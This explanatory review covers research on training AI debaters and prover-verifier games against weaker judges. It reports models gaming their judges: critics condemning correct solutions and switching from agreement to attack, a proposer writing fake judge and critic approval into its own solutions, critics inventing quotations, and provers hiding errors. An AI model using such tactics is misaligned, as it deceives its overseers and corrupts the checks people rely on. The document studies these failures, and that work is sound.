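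## Critics trained on competition mathematics, 2026

Reinforcement learning produces no written strategies like those of Reedi and colleagues, so readers have only the speeches to examine. In 2026 Wells and colleagues published transcripts from a reinforcement learning run in which they trained a language model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. Kenton and colleagues discuss this as concurrent work. The proposals became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to condemn solutions so harshly that the judge began rejecting correct ones.

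### Two-turn and four-turn debates

The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions with known answers. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. The frozen judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and the Qwen model without the debate training in another.

In the two-turn format, the proposer writes a solution and the critic writes a critique, then the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn format adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. Both players write private notes before their first turn. Each text, including the notes, is limited to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words. Nobody assigns the proposer an answer.

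The researchers compared the debates with two kinds of single-player training. In one, the reward was the verdict of a judge that read the solution without any critique, and they expected this to perform worst. In the other, the reward was whether the final answer was right. They expected this to perform best because the reward didn't depend on a judge.

Each training step used 64 questions, with eight debates on each. The algorithm compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers on the same question, did the same for the critics, and raised the probability of outputs that earned above-average rewards.

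### Better proposals and worse verdicts

Accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, the two debate formats finished between the floor and the ceiling, as hoped. With the Qwen judge, the four kinds of training were hard to tell apart. That judge could already separate correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

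It seems odd that a judge can get worse while the model it rewards gets better. The explanation lies in the comparison among eight attempts at the same question. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the chance that the judge accepts a correct one, and b the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. Then

agreement with the truth = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

average advantage of a correct solution = a − b

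As an invented example, suppose that early in training 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones. The judge is right 81% of the time, and a correct solution earns 0.5 more on average than an incorrect one. Suppose that later 80% of solutions are correct, but the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. The judge is now right only 42% of the time, but a correct solution still earns 0.2 more. Wells and colleagues describe the effect similarly, saying that a proposal will probably lose but the proposer still does best by writing the best one it can.

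The formula also shows that agreement with the truth is a slightly unfair measure of the judge. A judge that rejects everything is right about 1 − p of the time, so its score drops as the proposer improves, even if its behaviour doesn't change. The rate at which the judge rejects correct solutions doesn't have this problem, and that rate rose too.

### How far to trust the accuracy gain

The published curves come from a single random seed. The researchers say their other experiments were consistent with these curves, but they had not run a larger analysis. They estimate that a four-turn run of 100 steps cost about $250, so running four configurations three times each would have cost around $3,000. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) still cites the original project update, which suggests that no fuller paper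 has replaced it.

Wells and colleagues also admit that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. They worked harder on the debate prompts than on the single-player baseline's, and they did little to improve the Llama judge. Part of debate's lead over the baseline could therefore come from better prompts. They had not yet trained a proposer against a fixed critic, so the runs can't show whether training the critic helped.

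Kenton and colleagues object to the dataset because the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training began, both at solving the problems and at judging solutions. They suspect that the 768-token limit was meant to weaken the model artificially. If so, some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. A model that usually solves a problem in a thousand tokens will fail when it has to stop earlier, and almost any reward that favours finished solutions will train it to write shorter ones. That would fit the rise in accuracy in every run, whatever the source of the reward.

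None of this casts much doubt on the finding that the verdicts got worse. The critic's behaviour is visible in the transcripts and appeared with both judges. The choice of prompts is also less likely to explain it, because the researchers had tuned the prompts in the hope of good debates.

### What the critics learned to write

The researchers read transcripts and concluded that the critic had learned to give an extremely harsh critique every time. It repeated that "the proposal is incomplete", that "it fails to meet the standard of a complete proof" and that it was "not sufficient as a proof". They call this the spurious-critique strategy.

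These complaints are hard to refute because they are often irrelevant to whether the answer is correct. MATH questions require an answer, and a solution can reach the right one without proving every step. The token limit probably made the problem worse, since a short solution nearly always leaves something out. A critic can therefore call almost any solution incomplete without writing anything plainly false, and a weak judge may treat that as a reason to reject it. The researchers were unsure whether they had defined the judge's three possible verdicts correctly.

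In the four-turn format, the critic first wrote that "the proposal appears correct", then used its final turn to announce that "the proposal is INCORRECT". The researchers call this the back-stab. The proposer has nothing to rebut after the first statement and no chance to answer the second.

It is unclear why training would produce the agreement as well as the attack. Agreeing and then attacking may have won more often than attacking twice. A simpler explanation is that the untrained model already tended to agree with correct solutions, and the reward mainly changed the last turn, where a change had the most effect on the verdict. Comparing the win rates of critics that attacked once and critics that attacked twice would help distinguish these explanations.

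The drift here is in how informative the critic's words are, and it isn't structural. The sentences are grammatical, and the capital letters would barely affect a fluency score. Unlike a debater with an assigned answer, this critic was free to agree with a correct solution, but it came to condemn correct solutions anyway. If it called 95% of correct solutions and 98% of incorrect ones wrong, a reader who thought a solution 80% likely to be correct should lower that estimate only to about 79.5% on reading the word "incorrect". The word has almost stopped carrying information, though it still influenced the Llama judge.

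It is less clear how common each habit was, because the researchers described the habits from manual reading and gave no counts. They published full transcripts for 20 randomly chosen questions at six hand-picked points in training, far more than Radhakrishnan published for Claude 2. Anyone could use these transcripts to count how often a stock complaint occurs at each point.

### Why the critic came to condemn everything

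Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right. If 80% of solutions are correct and the judge follows an honest critic, the critic wins only 20% of debates. A critic that condemns every solution wins 60% if the judge rejects half of the correct solutions and all of the incorrect ones. The gap widens as the proposer improves, because honest objections become rarer.

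The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, which evidently did not prevent the spurious critiques. The researchers distinguish between choices that decide where training starts, such as prompts and initial weights, and choices that decide where it leads, such as the turn order and the reward. They expect the first kind to matter less as runs get longer. Their short runs cannot test this guess, but the critic's behaviour is at least consistent with it.

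Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with a solution. They found that most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening stance, while rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. They also found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. But this skill helps the judge only if the critic's stance depends on what it has worked out, so a critic that always attacks gives the judge no useful information, however good it is at mathematics.

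The other cause the researchers name is that the critic speaks last. In both formats, the proposer can't answer an accusation made in the critic's final turn, even though the longer format gives the proposer an extra turn. Some earlier, independent evidence also suggested that taking turns can bias a judge toward the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously. But because the critic spoke last in every debate Wells and colleagues ran, their results can't separate the effect of turn order from that of the reward.

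The judge's weakness also contributed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports gains from debate only where the judge was above a certain level of ability, and Llama 3.1 8B may well fall below it. Carro and colleagues tested the same model and two other small open-weight judges on factual claims about science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides and had not been trained to win. Reading the debates still lowered the accuracy of all three judges when they started with no induced beliefs, though only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant.

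Still, a better judge seems to have delayed the outcome without changing it. The Qwen judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly on its own, yet it rejected more correct ones as training went on. Wells and colleagues therefore expect similar behaviour from these formats with other models and kinds of problem.

### Penalties, simultaneous closings and other repairs

The researchers suggest two changes, neither of which they had tested when they published. One is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. This would give the critic a reason to stay quiet about correct solutions, but the judge deciding which critiques are spurious during training would presumably be the same one that couldn't recognize them before. The proposer could also win by calling every critique spurious, much as one of Arnesen and colleagues'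 debaters falsely accused its opponent of inventing a quotation.

The other suggestion is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. This removes the advantage of speaking last but doesn't prevent the back-stab, because the proposer still wouldn't know that the critic was about to reverse its position. It could only defend itself in advance against attacks the critic hadn't made. Carro and colleagues also found, with their small models, that simultaneous writing isn't enough to protect a weak judge.

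Freezing the critic would stop it from learning any of these tricks. Arcadia's best-of-N experiments gave some reason to try this, because optimizing the critic hardly improved the proposals. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the two sides have to train together. With harder problems and a word limit on critiques, their judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did in single-player training.

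Wells and colleagues were also exploring debates in which both players offer a solution and the judge picks the better one, so that neither side earns its reward purely from rejection. In their early attempts, the two players often wrote essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about superficial details, which is a poor basis for training and an obvious source of empty prose.

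They acknowledge that patches may not add up to a sound protocol, because each fix could expose a subtler failure. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives some support for this worry. Guan and Hou trained agents in a different game, prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a game rewards good behaviour at equilibrium, gradient-based training can fail to reach that equilibrium.

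### Whether only the proposer's language matters

A developer who trains a model this way would normally deploy it to write solutions without any debate. Wells and colleagues raise the argument that the critic's language might then not matter, because the critic exists to improve the proposals, the proposals improved, and users never read a critique.

The argument is reasonable for these runs, but it depends on correct solutions continuing to earn more than incorrect ones. Once the judge rejects everything, a and b are both zero, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same, and the proposer stops learning anything useful. The Llama judge was moving in that direction. In mathematics, a developer can watch the accuracy curve and stop training in time. But the researchers mainly want to train models to do open-ended alignment research, where most tasks have no answer key. They note that a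 developer could still run periodic checks on the few that do.

A bad critic can also shape the proposer's prose. When all eight attempts at a question are correct, their rewards differ only because of chance and how well each attempt's wording withstood the critic's objections. For a question the model solves 90% of the time, all eight attempts are correct about 43% of the time, and more often as accuracy rises. If the critic often objects that a solution falls short of a complete proof, the wording that survives may be defensive, padded with formal phrases and assurances of rigour. Nobody has measured whether the proposals changed in this way, and a score for the final answer wouldn't show it.

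Because the two roles normally share weights in self-play, the model that learned to praise a solution and then denounce it is also the one the developer deploys. Kenton and colleagues mention that shared weights may let the two roles interfere with each other's learning, and they cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment. The mathematics scores don't measure whether a habit of spurious criticism spreads beyond the critic's prompt. Giving the two players separate weights would remove most of this concern but require twice the memory.

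Discarding the critic also gives up a benefit that Irving and colleagues wanted from debate, help for a person who can't check an answer alone. A critic that pointed to the faulty step in a long solution would be worth deploying by itself, but the one these runs produced would label nearly every solution inadequate.

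## Gemini debaters trained with word limits, 2026

Debate training needs a game that keeps the critic useful, because a critic that condemns every solution doesn't help the judge tell good solutions from bad ones. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that debate kept a weak judge reliable for much longer than single-player training did. The proposer's language stayed mostly free of tricks, but the critic's did not, and the researchers got their result only after limiting each critique to 150 words or fewer.

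### A strong solver and a weaker judge

The experiment trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had already gone through supervised training, and this model played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Flash Lite solves about 66% of them alone. Flash started slightly below that and soon overtook its judge, which reproduces the case debate researchers are interested in, where the supervisor is weaker than the model it supervises.

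In the main format, one critique follows the solution, and the judge then casts eight votes on the final answer. The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Each extra vote the critic sways therefore raises its reward by 0.125, even if it doesn't win.

The researchers compared this with a single-player run without the critic, and with a run that rewarded the proposer only when its answer matched the answer key, which gives a rough ceiling. A longer debate format also let the proposer reply to the critique.

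To assign reward to individual turns, the algorithm picks one turn at random for each problem and generates everything before it once. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. The versions share the same history, so differences in reward mostly reflect differences in that turn.

The reward does not measure clarity, but the proposer's prompt requires reasoning that is "exceptionally legible, robust, and easy for the judge to follow", since the judge may be less capable. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic will look for flaws even in correct solutions.

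### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues define judge hacking as a fall, during training, in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It uses four counts. TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. Then

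MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0.

In an invented example, a judge reviews 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. Early in training it accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones, so it is right 84% of the time and its MCC is 0.61. Later it accepts all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. It is still right 73% of the time, but its MCC has dropped to 0.27. A judge that accepted every solution would be right 70% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't show how rarely the judge now rejects wrong solutions.

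The same coefficient can also be written as

MCC = (a − b)·√(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

where p is the share of solutions that are correct, a and b are the chances that the judge accepts a correct and an incorrect solution, and q is the share it accepts overall. The factor a − b is the extra reward that a correct solution earns on average, which is what kept the proposer learning on the MATH questions while its judge got worse. MCC depends on p as well, so it can move when the judge's behaviour hasn't changed. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, it is 0.61 when 70% of solutions are correct and 0.49 when 90% are. Accuracy in the Gemini runs stayed well below 90%, so this effect is small.

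### A higher peak that lasted

| Reward for the proposer | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% | Held |
| Match with the answer key | 77.3% | Held |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the single-player run and the ceiling. In the single-player run, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. Under debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer.

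The two-point difference at the peak is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three single-player runs and four debate runs, and the ceiling comes from a single run. They also located each peak using the answer key, which a developer working on open-ended tasks would not have.

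They therefore care more about debate holding its peak accuracy. Without an answer key, nobody knows when to stop training, so a method that loses accuracy after its peak will probably make the model worse without anyone noticing.

Debate may have held up longer partly because it trained more slowly. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut debate's learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly also learns to hack more slowly. A single-player run at the same reduced rate would show how much of the difference remains. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain debate's higher peak.

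In self-play, the win rate can stay steady while both players improve at the same pace, so the researchers tested for improvement by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, but the critic stopped after roughly 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies.

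### A proposer that wrote its own verdict

During training, the single-player proposer began inserting commentary into its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. These tactics earned it high rewards for wrong answers.

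Kenton and colleagues published one such solution in full. In the problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 to a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answers 128, one for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that could still be on the pile, assuming that letter 9 arrives next and goes to the top. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, and counting those cases gives 704.

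The solution begins as ordinary mathematics. Halfway through, the proposer starts writing as Bob, the opponent its prompt had promised, although this run had no such opponent. Writing as Bob, it goes through a checklist, agrees with every step and finds no flaws. It then adds remarks attributed to the judge that praise the logic as clear. Finally, it marks its own instructions as complete, "exceptionally legible (done) and robust (done)", predicts an "easy win", and ends in fragments about being rewarded.

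The real judge accepted all of it. In its evaluation, the judge retold the argument step by step but reversed one step, putting letter 9 last in the afternoon when the solution had put it first. It still called the reasoning sound, so it cannot have been checking closely. Over the whole run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Anyone can see the drift here. The fragments at the end are structural drift. The invented approval is pragmatic drift, because the judge apparently treated it as evidence, whereas a person would read it as a solver talking to itself. The word "legible" also no longer describes the text. The prompt set legibility as a standard, and the proposer learned to claim that it had met it.

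A habit like this can spread easily because it works on any problem. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the model rewarded for correct answers overfitted badly, doing much better on its training problems than on new ones. The model rewarded by the judge had a much smaller gap in reward between the two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do. For example, a debater can add a fake endorsement to any answer, whereas skill in geometry helps little with a counting problem.

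With a critic in the game, the proposer did not show these hacking behaviours late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. One likely reason is that a real critic now responded to the solution and could easily have contradicted an imaginary critic's approval, but the researchers have not established this. They partly automated their reading of the transcripts, and they say they don't fully understand which hacking behaviours debate prevents.

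### What the critics learned to argue

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late training it rarely did. It developed two main strategies. One was to point out steps the proposer really had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. Quibbles rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won one or two of the eight votes, which raised the critic's averaged reward.

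The better critiques could be precise. In one problem, the task was to find the minimum value of an expression in three positive numbers, and the proposer's answer came to about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that the proposer had used a boundary value that no three positive numbers can produce, because the cubic equation behind the solution has only one real root there. The objection was correct, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The two values are close enough that a rough numerical check might have missed the mistake. The judge worked through the objection at length and rejected the proposer's answer.

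Another published critique uses nearly the same words against a correct solution. The problem asks when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and the critic accuses the proposer of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The proposer did not contradict itself, and the judge rejected the charge. The critic missed a real quibble, which is that one of the proposer's two answers produces the sequence −2, 0, 0, and this is not geometric under some textbook definitions.

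Both critiques call the flaw they allege "the single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the critic's prompt, which asks for an error of that kind. The critic now uses the phrase for sound and unsound objections alike, so a reader learns nothing from it. Similarly, the critic on the MATH questions made "incorrect" nearly meaningless by applying it to everything.

The critic made the false accusation even though its default prompt cast it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who had to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that the solution was correct. After training, critics that started from either prompt behaved in the same adversarial, nitpicking way.

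Instructions to deceive had more mixed results. The researchers told some proposers to hide a mistake and give a wrong final answer. At first these proposers obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that they mentioned the instruction in the solution. Later they ignored it and solved the problems normally, reaching about the same peak accuracy as the others. Critics told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The reward penalized wrong answers but not successful lies, so only the critics kept following their instructions.

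### Bold type, capitals and invented quotations

To see how much depended on the judge, the researchers weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. This left it little chance of solving a problem itself. Judge hacking appeared sooner, and in the single-player run the proposer again impersonated the judge, with lines such as "The judge is convinced".

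In debates before this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it put these claims in bold type and capital letters. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The proposer's text was a few paragraphs above, so anyone could have checked the quotations. Unlike the hidden-passage debates of Khan and colleagues, these debates had no program to mark quotations as verified.

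With the weakened judge, MCC was more stable in debates where the proposer could give a rebuttal than in debates without one, which in turn did better than the single-player run. The rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. With the full-strength judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage because the judge's performance was already stable.

The rebuttals, however, were not well written. The proposer also began using bold type, capitals and accusations. In one published debate, the critic does not claim there is an error and only asks the judge to look carefully at a derivative and the conclusions drawn from it. The proposer replies that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and that the critique is baseless. The derivative was correct, and the judge ruled for the proposer in four sentences that confirm the final sum and dismiss the critique as no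 valid challenge to it. Kenton and colleagues call the improved verdicts a tentative positive sign but admit that the later turns were not what they had hoped for.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a similar dependence on the judge in debates without training. Criticism improved verdicts more when the judge used it as a prompt to check the solution than when the judge took it on authority. A judge with no room to reason can do little except take criticism on authority, and capital letters and confident quotations are suited to persuading such a judge. Rebuttals added little in those debates, but the weakened-judge runs suggest that they can matter in training.

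### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that, in preliminary runs without a word limit, ever-longer critiques won on almost every problem and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to going second, since the critic can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

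As a remedy, the researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and players received a penalty proportional to the number of words over it. Solutions and the players' private notes had no limit, so the critic could still think at length but had to choose what to tell the judge. The researchers pooled the runs with the three limits because their behavior was similar enough.

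The word limit restored balance but didn't remove the underlying behavior. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held. A penalty on words doesn't discourage emphasis, because a word in capitals counts the same as one in lower case. In their post, Kenton and colleagues call such tactics judge hacking and describe critics demanding a verdict on the grounds of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

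Some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker reader, so the word limit also forces critics to leave them out or assert them without the argument. The critique of the minimum problem worked because one sentence of algebra was enough. The researchers list finding a less restrictive way to balance the game as one of the main tasks for future work, and suggest that stronger judges, or rules in the judge's prompt, might allow longer critiques. The judge's prompt already contained a rule against persuasive language, though, so there is reason to doubt that adding rules would help.

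Kenton and colleagues would also discard the critic's turns at deployment. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the solutions are correct. Even so, they call the content of the critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work. They worry that whatever restrains the critic's tricks may also suppress a substantive objection, letting a subtle flaw in a solution go unnoticed.

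### Alternatives that failed

Besides debate, the researchers tried a remedy in which they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They reasoned that a wrong solution should be easier to spot beside a correct one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This preliminary test used the full dataset, with no problems held back for validation.

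They also required the proposer to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary single-player run and then fell faster, although the format should make solutions easier to check and a human grader would like it. The researchers speculate that the formatting took capacity away from the mathematics. Debates that allowed a draw did no better than single-player training either.

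In a side experiment on honest critics, the researchers froze the proposer and trained a critic with the answer key in two ways. One critic acted as a judge. It was rewarded for correctly labelling solutions right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. The other was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly.

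The model could therefore tell right from wrong but had difficulty convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick too firmly to its first impression. They did not analyse the wording of these critiques, so nobody knows whether the honest critic learned to explain more clearly or developed tricks of its own.

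### Training against a model's own verdicts

A judge can be easy to fool even if it is hard to correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts. Each model answered every grade-school mathematics question four times and judged its answers without an answer key. It was then trained by preference optimization to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play because one model is both writer and judge, but it is structurally single-player training because there is no opponent.

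Zhou mostly had the models answer in a rigid format with little room for reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 went from accepting 72% of answers to accepting 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded true answers instead and changed nothing else, the inflation in acceptance disappeared.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, since only wrong answers can be accepted by mistake. At 20% accuracy the gap can be at most 80 points, and it reached about 74 in training. When the models could reason at length and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. By the same limit, the judge could overestimate the Gemini proposer's accuracy by at most about 27 points at its single-player peak of 72.6%, and by more as its accuracy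 fell.

Among the wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted, those written after training were tidy, contained arithmetic errors, and were shorter on average than those written before. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3, a Google model, and the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three runs. In those three, the share of outputs cut off at the length limit also rose, from 14% to between 40% and 44%. A length check would have flagged those three Gemma runs but not the Qwen runs.

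The errors also persuaded judges that had taken no part in training. After training, judges from three developers all accepted 581 of the wrong answers. Of the 255 that had not convinced all three before training, 117 had convinced none. Requiring unanimous approval still let through 55% of wrong answers, and training directly against the three-judge panel raised the panel's error rate. Success with a second judge, the test Arnesen and colleagues applied to their debaters, may therefore mean only that the judges share a weakness.

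The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to work out its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. When it was only told to recompute the problem, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first and accept only a match, even though it could still see the candidate's text. In another version, the judge didn't see the candidate's answer until it had solved the problem. Zhou used this version as the training reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented reward hacking but didn't improve the model's accuracy in mathematics.

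In the single-player Gemini run, the judge's evaluations shrank, and it retold the proposer's steps instead of solving the letters problem itself. Having the judge commit to its own answer first might have stopped the impersonation from being rewarded. But Flash Lite gets about a third of such problems wrong, and in those cases it would reject a correct solution. Zhou found that on programming problems, committing first helped the larger judges but hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge too weak to solve the problem needs some other kind of help, which is the reason for having a critic. Zhou regards debate as a separate and complementary mechanism and did not test it.

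Zhou's remedy also needs a final answer that a program can compare, and Kenton and colleagues tested debate only on mathematics, where such answers exist. They scored only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad steps could still count as a success. They expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones in subjective domains, where there is no fixed answer to check a confident but weak argument against.

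## Whether people can follow text optimized for a judge

Most debate-training studies used model judges, so they show little about how the optimized text reads to people. The best evidence about human readers comes from outside debate training. In some experiments, people checked solutions, arguments and programs written by models trained with reinforcement learning. In others, they read debates between models that had not been trained to win.

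### Correct answers that people could not check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and asked contractors to check its solutions. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution as a whole, not just its final answer. The researchers measured legibility by the contractors' accuracy and speed.

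In the baseline run, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and made more mistakes when judging solutions from later in training, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

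The training included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this did not prevent the drift. The time limit probably exaggerates the harm, since a long solution takes longer to read even if it is clear.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

To remedy this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, an idea from earlier theoretical work. The prover is a single model whose prompt assigns it either a helpful role, in which it tries to convince the verifier with a correct solution, or a sneaky role, in which it tries to do so with an incorrect one. The verifier is a much smaller model that reads one solution at a time and scores how likely it is to be correct.

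Training alternates between the two models over several rounds. The verifier trains on solutions written by the starting model and by the provers from earlier rounds. These solutions have known answers, and half are correct. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the verifier's training examples carry over.

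The prover's reward is based on comparing several attempts at the same problem. An attempt whose verifier score is no better than average receives −1. An attempt that scores above average receives a reward equal in size to its margin over the average, which is positive if the answer suits the prover's role and negative otherwise. A helpful prover that beats the average by 2 points receives 2 for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one, so its most convincing mistakes receive the largest penalties. This reward requires an answer key, which the debate studies mostly try to do without.

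Contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds of the game went on. By the end, they checked them about as well as they had checked solutions from the starting model, before reinforcement learning, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model.

The sneaky prover's early mistakes were obvious, but later ones could be as small as one sentence turned into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of them over time, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The researchers were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people in both roles. This transfer is the strongest evidence that a weak model can stand in for a human reader.

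The game worked with verifiers roughly 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by pretraining compute. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Poorly tuned settings could explain both failures.

In another version, the prover was not assigned a role, and its reward was the verifier's score alone, whether or not its answer was correct. The verifier still became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly across rounds. The data came from the same flawed pilot. This reward is the closest to the one used in debate training, though a debater also has an opponent.

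### The cost in accuracy and later attempts to avoid it

Training a prover to write legible solutions lowered its accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the prover trained in the game and 80% for the model trained only to be correct. To avoid the loss, they train a solver to get answers right and use a separate translator model to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this approach as future work.

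| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama 2, 7B) | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Prover from a rerun of the original game | 22.3% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The tax is larger in the rerun than in the original, perhaps because this prover could not reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

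Their reward is meant to discourage the translator from making the solver's wrong answers convincing, but the translator still earns a higher reward by making them somewhat convincing. With four attempts per problem, the deduction for a convincing wrong answer is at most about 1.7 points, while any attempt with a below-average verifier score loses 2.

Kim and Lee ran no human experiments. They observed that the translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, which might help human readers or might only reflect what the verifier scores highly.

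Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) also used models as readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they gave small models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether those models could finish the problem. Across the 12 stronger models, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness to weak readers was only −0.39, which only partly supports the paper's claim that the most accurate models helped least. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

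Kimi's reasoning was also among the longest and most repetitive. A small model can benefit from thousands of words that a person would give up on. Roytburg and colleagues would rank such a text as highly useful to a weak reader, so they measure length and repetition separately.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a strong "senior" model to keep its reasoning easy for a weaker "junior" to follow. It reports how often each phrase appears per million tokens, which the debate studies do not. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the senior favoured the headings and labels of a formatted report. After tandem training, it used more connecting phrases, such as "That is" and "This gives". These sound like a patient explanation, but again no human readers tested whether they help.

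### Arguments that misled people with the story in front of them

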